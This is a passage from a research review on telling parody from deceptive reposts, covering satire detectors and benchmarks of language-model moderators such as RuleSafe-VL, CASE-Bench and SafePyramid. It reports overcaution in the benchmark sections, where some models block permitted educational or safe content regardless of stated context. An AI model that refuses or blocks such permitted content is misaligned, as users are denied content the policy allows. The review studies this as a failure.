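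Signs in the content can also mislead. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a misinformation detector that uses only the text. A language model scores each text on 19 features, including emotional language, a threatening enemy, internal contradictions and irony. A statistical model then combines the most useful scores into a risk index. The detector correctly classified about 79% of the texts held back for testing. Those texts were labelled only true or false, so the figure doesn't measure how well the detector handles parody.

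Spitale and Germani acknowledge that satire and parody share features with misinformation, such as heightened emotion, villains and claims that nobody could disprove. Their tool advises more caution when it detects irony, but it can't separate irony from misinformation if the other features are strong. They call this a "structural limitation" of any approach that relies on linguistic form without access to the author's intent or the wider context.

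A platform could estimate p for its own clips by judging each posting together with its caption and account, then counting the deceptions. Showing people the bare clip and averaging their guesses would be easier, but it would measure how people judge the clip, not how often it is posted to deceive. Ushio and colleagues describe a similar problem in image recognition, where people had labelled shrunken pictures. When researchers treated the labellers' disagreement as the true uncertainty, their estimate of the lowest possible error rate was higher than an existing model's error rate, because the pictures were harder for the people than for the model.

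The value of p can also change while the clip stays the same. Elkan derived how a probability should change when one class becomes more common. Suppose a tenth of political clips are deceptive and a model correctly gives one clip a 50% chance of being deceptive. If the deceptive share doubles to a fifth before an election, and parodies and deceptions each look the same as before, the probability for that clip rises to about 69%. A classifier whose only input is the clip cannot take the election into account.

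### What context can add

The limit applies to systems that see only content. A system that also receives the caption, the account or a user's conversation with an AI model can treat identical artifacts differently. Its lowest possible error rate is found by applying the same formula to each combination of artifact and context, then averaging the results. For an ideal classifier, extra context never raises this rate, but it may not lower it.

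Suppose the platform in the example also knows how old each account is. Old accounts made 800 of the postings, of which 5% are deceptive. New accounts made the other 200, of which 30% are deceptive. A posting from a new account is therefore six times as likely to be deceptive. But most postings in both groups are still parody, so the platform would still make the fewest mistakes by allowing everything, and it would miss the same 100 deceptions as before.

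The account's age becomes useful if the two errors are not equally harmful. If a wrongful block counts as one unit of harm and a missed deception counts as five, allowing everything causes 500 units and blocking everything causes 900. Blocking only the new accounts causes 340, from 140 wrongful blocks and 40 missed deceptions at five units each.

The context also has to be true. A deceiver who copies a parodist's caption and account style can produce a post that matches the parody in everything the system sees, so the system cannot tell the two apart even when it considers context. Borges's narrator recommends making dull books more exciting by attributing them to the wrong authors, for example by reading *The Imitation of Christ* as if James Joyce had written it. A moderator who believes a false account of where a clip came from will similarly misread it.

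Even true context can cause a system to make errors if the system gives it too much weight. Spitale and Germani withheld each text's source from their tool. They cite their earlier research, in which language models' judgements of texts were consistent until the source was disclosed, and then became systematically biased.

Human reviewers often lack context too. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one participant says that even with a solid policy, it can be hard to decide correctly because "there's so much missing context", some of which a reviewer may be unable to get. Standard review tools may omit relevant details, and friendly banter can look like real abuse. A platform can pass a caption or an account's age to a classifier fairly easily, but what Valéry knew about Menard is much harder to pass on because friends rarely write such things down.

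## What trained satire detectors learn from text and images

A content-only detector can't tell identical posts apart, but researchers have built detectors that classify different texts fairly well. Some separate satire from ordinary news. Others separate satire from fake news, which is closer to what a platform with a parody exception needs, because both are untrue and the platform wants to remove only the fake news.

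### How researchers build and test a detector

Researchers start with a corpus, a large collection of example texts, and label each text. Reading every article would take too long, so they usually label by publisher. For example, they label everything from The Onion as satire and everything from The New York Times as regular news. They train a model on most of the corpus, then test it on the rest.

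Studies of satire detectors often report results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts labeled satire that are satire. Recall is the share of all satirical texts that the model identifies. With precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

In *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire*, Levi, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on a corpus of 283 fake news stories and 203 satirical ones, mostly about American politics. Unusually, the people who assembled the corpus had labelled the stories by content and found an article from a reliable source to rebut each fake one. BERT reached an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for an older method based on word counts.

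BERT's score fell to 0.61 when it was given only the headlines. If that score is for satire, a model could get 0.59 by calling every story satirical, so the headlines alone were of little use. That is a problem for moderation, because people scrolling through a feed often see only the headline. Levi and colleagues also found that first-person pronouns were a sign of satire and passive verbs with no named actor a sign of fake news, and that satire was harder to read than fake news.

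Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, ran a much larger test, with 10,000 satirical and 10,000 fake news titles from Reddit. They trained ten language models, all small by current standards. The most accurate, MiniLM, classified 87.6% of the held-out titles correctly. It mistook about 13% of the satire for fake news and 12% of the fake news for satire. RoBERTa-base was almost as accurate, but it got 8% of the satire wrong and 17% of the fake news. A company could change the balance between these errors by moving the classification threshold. Across all thresholds, RoBERTa-base separated satire from fake news best, with an AUC of 95.4%. Even TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters compared with RoBERTa-base's 125 million, reached 82.4% accuracy, which suggests that fairly simple features of the wording are enough to classify many of the titles.

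Chhetri and colleagues call their result a substantial improvement on earlier studies, which reported accuracies from the mid-70s to the low 80s in percent. But those studies used different data, and the fake news in WISE is unusual.

The titles come from Fakeddit, a dataset of over a million posts from 22 Reddit communities (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019, *r/Fakeddit*). Every post in a community has the same label. The satire comes from four communities, including one for The Onion and one for fake album covers. Half of WISE's fake news comes from one community, photoshopbattles, where one user posts a picture and others reply with edited versions. A typical caption there is "three corgis larping at the beach", although WISE used only titles longer than 50 characters. The other half comes from communities for propaganda posters, fake facts and clickbait.

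Chhetri and colleagues treat both halves as intentionally deceptive, but people who enter a photo-editing contest are hardly trying to fool the other contestants. Their models also received only the titles, not the edited pictures. The 88% accuracy mostly measures how well a model can tell satirical headlines from captions on edited photos and old posters. It may be very weak evidence of how well a model can identify hoaxes written to look like news.

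Nakamura and colleagues also tested models that used images. When sorting posts into six categories, their best model was right 77% of the time with text alone and 86% with text and images. With both, it still misclassified about a third of the satire, but only 3% of the edited photos. One satirical post it labelled as true was about a NASCAR race stopping for a family of ducks. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that satire looks like real news to anyone without enough background knowledge. The edited photos may have been easier to classify because they all came from one community, whose pictures and captions have a recognisable style.

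### The publisher confound

A model can score well on labels like these without learning anything about satire. If every satirical text comes from a few satirical sites, the model can learn each site's house style, such as its common phrases or the way its articles open. The publisher is then a confound, because it varies along with satire and could explain the score instead.

Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, tested how well a satire detector works on publishers absent from its training data. He collected nearly 64,000 German-language articles from regular and satirical publishers and removed author names and other marks that would identify the source. When he split the articles randomly between training and testing, the detector had an F1 score of 96.9%. But a second model of the same type correctly identified an article's publisher 98.4% of the time.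 When Stöckl kept one regular and one satirical publisher out of training and tested the detector on their articles, the F1 score fell to 76.3%.

The detector was still 88% accurate on publishers that were not in its training data, while calling every article regular news would have been 75% accurate, so it had probably learned something about satire in general. However, the test included only one satirical site, and another might have been easier or harder.

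Researchers can also try to remove the confound during training. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) collected about 330,000 German articles from four regular and eleven satirical publications for *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*. A shared part of their model turns each article into a list of numbers. One branch uses those numbers to classify the article as satire or not, and another uses them to predict the publication.

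The second branch learns to identify the publication as accurately as it can, while the shared part learns to make that difficult. At each step, training adjusts the shared part to reduce J_s − λJ_p, where J_s is the error in detecting satire and J_p is the error in naming the publication. Because λJ_p is subtracted, increasing the publication error helps reduce the total, and λ sets how much that error counts. If λ is zero, the shared part trains only to detect satire.

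| Training | Satire F1 | Publication F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adversarial penalty | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| With λ = 0.2 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| With λ = 0.7 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Always guessing the most common class | 0.0 | 37.8 |

With λ at 0.2, the adversarial model became much worse at identifying which publication an article came from, but hardly any worse at detecting satire. McHardy and colleagues also checked which words most influenced its decisions. Articles in the satirical Der Postillon carry the tag "dpo", a play on the name of the German news agency dpa. In one example, the ordinary model relied almost entirely on "dpo", while the adversarial model ignored it and gave more weight to the phrase "series of murders".

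Despite these scores, the model may still have recognised Der Postillon. That site supplied just over half of the satire but only 1.5% of all the articles. A model that recognised most of Der Postillon's articles and guessed the largest newspaper for everything else would have a publication score of about 39. The adversarial detector found 49% of the satire, and much of that may have come from this one site. A test like Stöckl's, on satirical sites left out of training, would help settle this.

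Raising λ to 0.7 lowered satire F1 by about ten points. McHardy and colleagues conclude that some cues help both to detect satire and to identify the publication, so it may be impossible to separate the two tasks completely. That seems plausible, since a satirical site's house style includes the way it jokes.

Another approach is to change the training texts. Ozturk, Cekinel and Karagoz (2025), in *Make Satire Boring Again*, used generative language models to reduce stylistic bias in a satire corpus. Detectors trained on the revised corpus were more robust in Turkish and English, but the method had little benefit for Llama-3.1, a larger language model.

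These methods make a detector better at judging unfamiliar satire, but they don't help when someone copies satire to deceive. If a hoax site reprinted a Postillon article word for word, the copy would include the "dpo" tag, and a detector that relied on the tag would still classify it as satire. A detector that ignored house style would also classify both copies the same way. To distinguish them, a detector needs information about who published each copy, just as knowing the publisher helped the regular reader of Esquire's blog in the Farah case.

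### Parody by ordinary users

Ordinary users are harder to identify by house style, and much of their parody is only a sentence or two long. *FanChuan* (2025) is a benchmark of 21,210 comments from heated online arguments, in four Chinese datasets and three English ones. Parody in the benchmark mostly means pretending to hold a view to mock it. In one argument, some opponents of bride prices, which a groom's family pays in parts of China, posed as supporters and told women never to marry a man who earned less than a million a year.

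Three native speakers read each comment with the surrounding discussion and labelled it by majority vote. Only about 6% of the comments were parody. The researchers trained smaller models on part of the data and gave the task to large language models without any training examples.

Most F1 scores were between 10% and 40%. GPT-4o averaged 24%, compared with about 12% for labeling every comment as parody. It did much better in English than in Chinese, scoring 40% on comments about a TikTok debate involving a Trump supporter and 9% on comments about a Chinese inventor's video.

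When the researchers added background on the topic and the comment being answered, GPT-4o's average score rose from 24.0% to 28.5%, and a trained RoBERTa model's rose from 16.4% to 21.2%. The score of Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model, fell from 20.6% to 18.0%. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse than the others. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better.

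The researchers also asked four models to explain their answers. One comment on the bride-price argument told a woman that a man who wouldn't hand over his salary wasn't worth having, and that she was wasting her priceless youth. The annotators called this parody because it was extreme. All four models classified it as sincere, and Claude 3.5's explanation was that the wording was natural, with no sign of exaggeration. The models may have missed the parody, but a sincere commenter could have written the same words. The annotators were also inferring the writer's purpose, although they had more information.

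A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One commenter praised the inventor's "idea" three times, using a Chinese word that sounds like "dog shit". All four models classified the comment as parody, but none explained it correctly. According to the researchers, the models relied mostly on style and tone.

### Explaining the joke

Current models are much better at explaining satire. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested models on 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. Each model could search the web before naming the real event, person or habit that the article mocked and explaining how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored both answers from 1 to 5.

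Four small open models did poorly at this. About half of their answers about the target got the lowest score, often because the model had repeated the article's invented characters and events as fact. Their explanations improved when the researchers asked for the reasoning in four steps: what kind of unreliable narrator tells the story, what the narrator claims, what the writer believes, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. On the Onion articles, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 2.9 to 3.8. The literary theory may not explain the improvement, because a version with the same four steps but no mention of a narrator usually produced larger gains.

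Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models hardly needed the extra instructions. With the ordinary prompt, their explanations averaged at least 4.9 out of 5 on 100 Betoota articles. They scored slightly lower for naming the target, at 4.1 and 4.5, but the best small model scored only 2.0 for this on the same site. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly answered without searching, even though Betoota's jokes depend on Australian politics and slang.

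The near-perfect scores warrant caution because they come from a single AI judge, which had no reference answers to check local facts against. To check the judge, three people scored 50 of Llama's responses. Their scores for explanations correlated with the judge's, but the three raters often disagreed with one another. Nobody did the same check on the GPT-5.6 answers. Still, the judge gave the small models much lower scores on the same task, so it was not lenient with every model.

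There is less evidence for images. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 test called YesBut, in which models that take both pictures and text correctly explained fewer than 60% of satirical memes. Those models are now two years old. Newer ones may well do better, but the Betoota test doesn't show whether they do because it used only text.

Explaining satire also differs from detecting deception. Every article in the study was satire, so the study didn't test whether models could tell satire from a hoax. A good model could probably explain why it is funny for a fake Kamala Harris to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire", but that explanation would be just as accurate for a copy that someone reposted to fool voters.

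### A test with matched pairs

All these studies compare different texts. WISE compares Onion headlines with captions on edited photos, so a model can succeed by finding any difference between them. A detector could score 99% on such a test and still classify only half of the postings correctly in a corpus of matched pairs if it received only the text.

Spitale and Germani concede that FakeSpotter can't separate irony from misinformation by a text's form alone. In their training data, false texts of up to 80 words had significantly higher irony scores than true ones, which made irony a sign of falsehood. The difference was not significant among longer texts, so the classifier for those texts leaves irony out.

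Researchers could build a better test from satire that people have reused to deceive, such as a satirical article that a hoax site copied without its satire label. They would pair each original posting with a deceptive one that has identical text, images or video. They would also record each posting's caption, account, earlier posts, date and likely audience.

The labels would need to be based on evidence the model does not receive, such as a poster's later admission or private messages disclosed in court. If annotators judged purpose from the caption and account alone, a model with the same information could score well by making the same guesses.

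Researchers could then run each system three times:

1. With only the artifact, it should get half the postings right.
2. With only the context, its score would indicate how much the caption and account reveal without the content.
3. With both, its score would indicate whether it can combine them.

The third run matters most for a platform. Whether language-model moderators use such context is a separate question, and ordinary accuracy would measure it poorly. A system that gets 70% of the postings right might get both right in 40% of the pairs and only one right in the other 60%. The right answers in a pair always differ, so getting only one right means the system gave both postings the same answer. The context therefore made no difference to its decision in most pairs. A stricter score would count a pair only if both answers were right. This system would then score 40%, random guessing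 would score 25%, and giving every posting the same answer would score zero.

Some pairs should be difficult, with the word "parody" in the deceiver's caption but not in the parodist's. The corpus would also need pairs in which the context changes but the right answer doesn't, such as when a fan reposts a parody with a new joke. Otherwise a system could do well by changing its answer whenever the caption changed.

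Researchers would also have to keep both postings in a pair together, in either the training set or the test set, and keep the test accounts out of training. Otherwise a model could learn which accounts deceive people, which is another form of the publisher confound.

Real pairs would be slow to collect because deceivers rarely admit to deceiving. Researchers could produce thousands of pairs quickly by writing the captions and account histories themselves. But one team's invented deceivers would probably sound alike, and a model could learn that style. A few hundred real pairs, kept only for testing, would help check for this.

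## Whether language-model moderators change their decision when the context changes

A language-model moderator that receives a post's caption, account description or stated purpose can treat two copies of the same video differently, but it won't necessarily do so. The most direct test is to keep the content fixed, change the context or the rule, and check whether the decision changes when it should. Researchers have published several such tests since 2025. They cover exceptions that depend on purpose, such as those for medical and educational images, but not the one for satire.

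### The same image with a different purpose

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. They started from published rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Experts broke these rules into 93 small conditions, which concern what the image or text contains, the setting or audience, or the purpose, such as raising awareness of violence.

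The experts also recorded 92 relations between the conditions. In 31 of these, one condition overrides another, and in 30 of those 31, a purpose overrides a ban on some kind of content. A parody exception has the same structure, since the purpose of mocking someone overrides a ban on fake footage.

The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each with an image and a text. The image and text are enough to decide 918 of them. The other 1,248 need more context, which Lu and colleagues supplied in two short lines. One line gives the audience (general or child-oriented), and the other gives the purpose (medical, educational, public safety or none). The model receives the policy, the image, the text and these two lines, and answers "compliant" or "non-compliant". For example, a photo of a deep wound might be allowed for a general audience if its purpose is educational but forbidden if it has no stated purpose.

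Lu and colleagues scored the answers with macro-F1 and context-pair accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the allowed versions and one for the forbidden versions. Context-pair accuracy is the share of cases in which the model answers every version correctly.

Suppose a test has four photos, each with an educational version that the policy allows and a version without a purpose that it forbids. A model allows the educational version of the first photo and forbids the other seven versions, so five of its eight decisions are right. For "allowed", its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%, giving an F1 of 40%. For "forbidden", its precision is 57% and its recall is 100%, giving an F1 of about 73%. The two F1 scores average to a Macro-F1 of about 56%. But the model got both versions right for only one of the four photos, so its context-pair accuracy is 25%. A model that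 forbade everything would have a Macro-F1 of 33% and a context-pair accuracy of zero.

The table gives the results, as percentages, for six of the models and for two human experts, who answered a sample of the same questions.

| | Macro-F1 | Every version right | Right when the answer is "allowed" | Right when the answer is "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 | 63.1 | 71.4 |
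| GPT-5.4 | 64.0 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6 | 28.5 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.1 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.7 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 100.0 |
| Human experts | 91.5 | 84.2 | – | – |

The best model got every version of a case right 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the experts. Random guessing would get 25% with two versions per case.

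These figures also suggest that the models failed mostly by giving the same answer when the context changed. On injury images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a Macro-F1 of 33.3% and a context-pair accuracy of zero. A model that forbids everything would get exactly these scores on a test where each case has one allowed and one forbidden version. If all the cases were paired this way, Claude Opus 4.6 got both versions right about 35% of the time, gave the same answer to both about 65% of the time, and almost never got both wrong.

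The smaller open models mostly answered "forbidden" regardless of context. InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 99.6% of the versions meant for children and 93.5% of those without a purpose, but only 27.3% of the educational versions and 6.8% of the public-safety ones. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was more even, at 72.1% for versions without a purpose, 65.3% for educational versions and 51.8% for public-safety ones. A model that treated satire the way InternVL3.5-8B treats public-safety versions would wrongly block nearly all of it.

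Training a model specifically for moderation did not solve this. LLaVAGuard-7B, built to judge whether images are safe, scored highest of all at recognising which content rules applied (83.7%), but almost lowest on rules about purpose (35.9%). It scored zero when Lu and colleagues asked it to read a policy and identify which rules override others.

These results may not fully apply to parody, because the benchmark gives the model the purpose as an established fact. A moderator judging a copy of Kohls's mock Harris advertisement would have to infer the purpose from a title or caption, which is harder, and the person who wrote the caption might be lying. On the other hand, some of the models' errors may come from caution that would be useful against liars. A one-line note that a gory photo is educational is weak evidence, and a moderator might reasonably doubt it, but this benchmark counts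 that doubt as a mistake.

The human score may also slightly overstate how well people moderate in practice. Real moderators have to judge ambiguous posts, but experts removed the cases that remained ambiguous after review and kept only those with an answer they could defend.

### Older models did better on simpler questions

Another test with paired contexts gave much better results, even though its models were older. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that look harmful and varied the context of each request. They based the contexts on contextual integrity, the theory that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who shares it with whom and under what conditions.

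According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the released data pair each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority on 89.5% of the combinations, Llama 3 70B on 86.1%, and GPT-4o on 77.8%, the lowest of seven models.

These scores are for single decisions, but they set a minimum for the stricter measure, the share of requests a model judged correctly in both contexts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on about 95 of the 900 combinations, so it was right in both contexts for at least 79% of the requests, even if every error fell on a different one. For GPT-4o the minimum is about 56%. Both are far above the 35% that the best model reached on RuleSafe-VL. A model that ignored the context could not have agreed with people this often, because their judgements changed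 substantially with it.

In CASE-Bench, the model judges whether a request is safe in a described situation, much as an ordinary person would. But in RuleSafe-VL, it has to find the policy clause that makes audience or purpose relevant, decide whether that clause overrides the ban, and apply it to a picture. I think models can use context when its relevance is obvious, but do much worse when they have to work out its relevance from a policy.

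Sun and colleagues found that the models, especially the commercial ones, disagreed with people most noticeably in safe contexts. InternVL erred in the same direction, treating requests as harmful even when the context made them acceptable.

### Noticing that context is missing

A moderator has to recognise that a case is underdetermined before it can abstain or pass the case to a person. Lu and colleagues tested this ability separately by giving each model the policy, the image and the text, but no audience or purpose, and asking whether the case was decidable or underdetermined. The best model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had a Macro-F1 of 64.5%, compared with 88.9% for the experts.

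Models erred in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised at least 90% of the decidable cases in each of the three subjects, but only between 4% and 13% of the underdetermined ones. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised between 33% and 54% of the underdetermined cases. InternVL3.5-8B recognised about 90% of them, but it also called most of the decidable cases underdetermined. A platform that used Gemini to choose which posts need human review would get a verdict on nearly every post, including most of those where the verdict depends on information Gemini hasn't seen. With InternVL, the platform would send reviewers most of the decidable posts as well as the underdetermined ones.

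The instructions may explain part of Gemini's result. They told the models not to answer "underdetermined" just because some information could theoretically be missing. A platform would probably want a similar instruction, since some information is always missing, but this one may have pushed some models to decide too often.

Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they added the experts' breakdown of the policy into conditions and relations. This raised InternVL's score by 5.5 points, the largest gain, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. In the other, they told the model to consider whether the policy contained several conditions and whether these affected one another. With this instruction, no model gained more than about two points, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.4.

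Neither remedy was a very strong test. The models already had the policy text, so the breakdown added little new information. The prompt that encouraged reasoning still required a structured answer with the verdict first and a short reason after it, so a model could work through the conditions before deciding only if it reasoned privately.

### The same text under a different rule

To apply a parody exception, a moderator must look past what a post says to what its author is doing. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested a similar skill by keeping the text fixed and changing the rule. They used three rules:

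- The appearance rule forbids text dominated by offensive or otherwise sensitive wording.
- The intention rule forbids text whose author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- The demonstration rule forbids practical instructions for harmful behaviour.

Someone who quotes a long string of threats in order to condemn them might break the appearance rule but neither of the others.

The texts came from four existing moderation datasets, whose labels don't separate these rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin therefore had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six qualities, a method they call DECO, and turned the ratings into labels with fixed formulas. For the intention rule, the formula uses the ratings for harmful subject matter (h), the author's approval (a) and the author's distance from the subject (d), which covers criticism, quotation and neutral reporting. A text breaks the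 rule if h > 3, a > 3 and a − d > 2. A text with h = 8, a = 5 and d = 4 would be labeled safe, because approval exceeds distance by only one point.

The six qualities don't include humour or irony. If GPT-4.1 took a deadpan parody of an extremist at face value, it would score the text high for approval and low for distance, and the formula would label the parody as harmful. The method can test whether models distinguish wording from intention, but it isn't designed for satire.

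Four models then judged each text under one rule at a time. Zhang, Peng and Loftin compared each model's answers for two rules on the same text. Same-label pair accuracy covers texts with the same right answer under both rules, and different-label pair accuracy covers texts whose right answer changes with the rule. On both measures, a model gets credit for a text only if it answers correctly under both rules.

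One text asks how to kill a person and get away with it. It breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because a question contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B classified it as breaking both, which counted as a failure. Among texts where the correct answers for the two rules differed, GPT-5.2 got both right for 17% to 53%, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 7% to 47%.

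The distinction between appearance and intention is closer to the one that matters for parody. On Civil Comments, a dataset of web comments, GPT-5.2 applied both a rule about appearance and a rule about intention correctly for 74% of the texts where the two rules disagreed, but for only 46% of the texts where they agreed. A model that flagged every text for its appearance and none for its intention would get both answers right for texts that look offensive but are meant harmlessly, and would get one answer wrong for every text on which the rules agree. GPT-5.2's errors followed a milder version of this pattern.

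Under the appearance rule, it found 94% of the Civil Comments texts that broke the rule, but only 63% of its decisions were right, because it also flagged many texts that didn't break it. According to Zhang, Peng and Loftin, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language. The instructions classed mild and incidental expressions as safe but didn't mention jokes or quotations, so a more explicit exception might have helped.

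Under the intention rule, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the violations in Civil Comments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25%. Their accuracy was above 90% because few of the comments broke the rule. On a dataset from OpenAI, where the harmful categories are more explicit, GPT-5.2 found 90% of the violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 80%. The models seem to recognise harmful intentions that people state openly but miss many that people only imply, and someone who reposts a parody to deceive has good reason not to state that intention.

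The low figures for Civil Comments may partly reflect wrong labels. Five people with a background in language research checked 200 texts, and their majority judgment matched the DECO labels 84% of the time on intention and 98% on demonstration. When violations are rare, a few harmless texts labelled as harmful can make up a large share of the labelled violations, so even a good model would seem to miss many. The five also found intention hard to judge, and any two of them agreed only 71% of the time.

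Another of the texts, a question about which piracy websites to avoid most, shows why they might disagree. DECO's formula labels it safe under the intention rule, but the text alone doesn't establish the intention, because a person looking for piracy websites could ask the same question as a trick.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) varied how detailed the models' instructions were and found that 95–96% of decisions stayed the same. That stability is desirable if the added detail doesn't affect the right answer, but it suggests that a more detailed policy alone will not change many decisions. Where two of the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Human annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40% of these cases, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the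 policy rather than the models.

### Exceptions inside a long policy

A real policy contains many rules, and a moderator has to work out which exception affects which rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each judged under three policies. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditional requirements, bringing the total to about 29. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

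In one example, a rule requires the chatbot to make clear that its guidance on using someone's social media posts isn't legal advice. If the user faces an urgent deadline, an exception waives that rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it breaks the exception's requirement rather than the original rule.

The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, usually about six. The table shows the percentage of conversations for which its list was exactly right.

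| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The fall from the first column to the second could reflect both the difficulty of exceptions and the length of the policies, since longer policies leave more room for error. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get all the rules right about 52% of the time on a list of 16 and about 31% of the time on a list of 29. GPT-5.5's results are close to this, so exceptions may have been no harder for it than other rules. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell further than the number of rules would explain. In the third column, both models were also clearly less accurate on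 each rule.

Most models' errors under the second policy involved exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation seemed to match it, while overlooking other details that ruled it out. A parody exception would be vulnerable to the same mistake. If a deceiver writes "parody" in a caption, a model might apply the exception because of that word and ignore an account history full of hoaxes meant to be believed. The model would then miss a deception, whereas the models in RuleSafe-VL more often erred by wrongly blocking content.

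GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is an OpenAI model made to apply a policy the user supplies. It almost never produced a correct list once the policy had exceptions, but it improved from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang, He and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and put the relevant parts of the policy together. This suggests a platform could ask separately whether a video breaks the rule on fake footage and whether the parody exception applies. The method requires many more calls to the model, and someone has to organise the policy first.

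More reasoning also helped here. On a score that allows a few errors in some lists, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from a low one to its highest added 5.5 points on the policy with exceptions and 14.5 points on the one with invented concepts, but little on separate rules. This is better evidence about reasoning than the prompt in RuleSafe-VL, because the setting changes how much the model reasons before it answers. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in steps, raised its exact matches on the policy with exceptions from 33.3% to 41.1% on a smaller sample.

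SafePyramid has no human scores for comparison, and the best possible score may be well below 100%. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models voted on the right answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the results. If 2% of the individual labels were wrong, a perfect model would match all 29 labels in a policy about 56% of the time.

### How close these tests come to satire

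AI companies have since released stronger models than those tested here, and the newer ones may well score higher. But greater general ability may not fix the problem. On RuleSafe-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to get every version of a case right.

Other tests have some of the features that a satire test would need. In *Case as Judge* (2026), content-safety experts wrote new exemptions that lower the risk level of some posts without changing the posts. The exemptions cover, for example, educational legal content and people's regret over a missed relationship. The moderation systems aren't told which posts qualify. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, where the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. *Towards Adaptive Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal LLMs* pairs each unsafe image and text with a safe counterpart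 by making small edits that change the intent. Because the edits alter the content, a model could succeed without using outside context.

Scharrenberg and Sun tested a model on parody itself, but didn't vary who posted the text or why. None of these studies pairs a parody with a deceptive repost of the same file.

A first version of such a test could take fairly little work. Researchers could use RuleSafe-VL's method, replacing its images with political videos and adding "satire" and "deception" to the list of purposes. If a model gave the same answer for both, even an explicitly stated purpose would not be affecting its decision. If it gave different answers, researchers could replace the stated purpose with a real caption and account history and see how much of the improvement remained.

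## Parody that is blocked and deception that passes as parody

In October 2020 the Babylon Bee published a story in which Senator Mazie Hirono demands that Amy Coney Barrett, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, be weighed against a duck to find out if she is a witch. The story borrowed a joke from the film *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* to mock Hirono's questioning of Barrett. According to Fox News' *Facebook censors Babylon Bee over satire piece about Dem senator*, Facebook took the post down for inciting violence and stopped the Bee's page from earning money. The Bee asked for a manual review, but Facebook stood by its decision. After the press took an interest, Facebook restored the post and apologised, saying that satire "can be difficult for our systems to identify".

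The Bee's chief executive, Seth Dillon, said in WORLD's *Can't take (away) a joke* that the line "We must burn her!" had triggered Facebook's automated flagging. Facebook didn't mention the line in its statement, but his explanation is plausible. On its own, the sentence calls for someone to burn a named woman. The context makes it a joke, because a satirical site attributed the line to a senator, borrowed it from a well-known comedy and illustrated it with an obviously edited picture of the senator and a duck. The automated system may have missed this context, but the manual reviewer could presumably see the whole article and still upheld the removal.

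Facebook applied a rule on incitement here, not one on deception, but parody is wrongly blocked through the same mistake. A system or a person reacts to the words and misses what the author is doing with them.

### The "Two Buttons" meme

Two months later, Facebook removed a cartoon that a US user had posted in a comment. It was a version of a popular meme in which a sweating man can't decide which of two buttons to press. The user had replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. The buttons were labeled with the claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians had been terrorists who deserved it. According to the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme*, two human moderators reviewed the comment, and each thought it broke a different rule. Facebook removed it under one rule and, after the user appealed, upheld the removal under the other.

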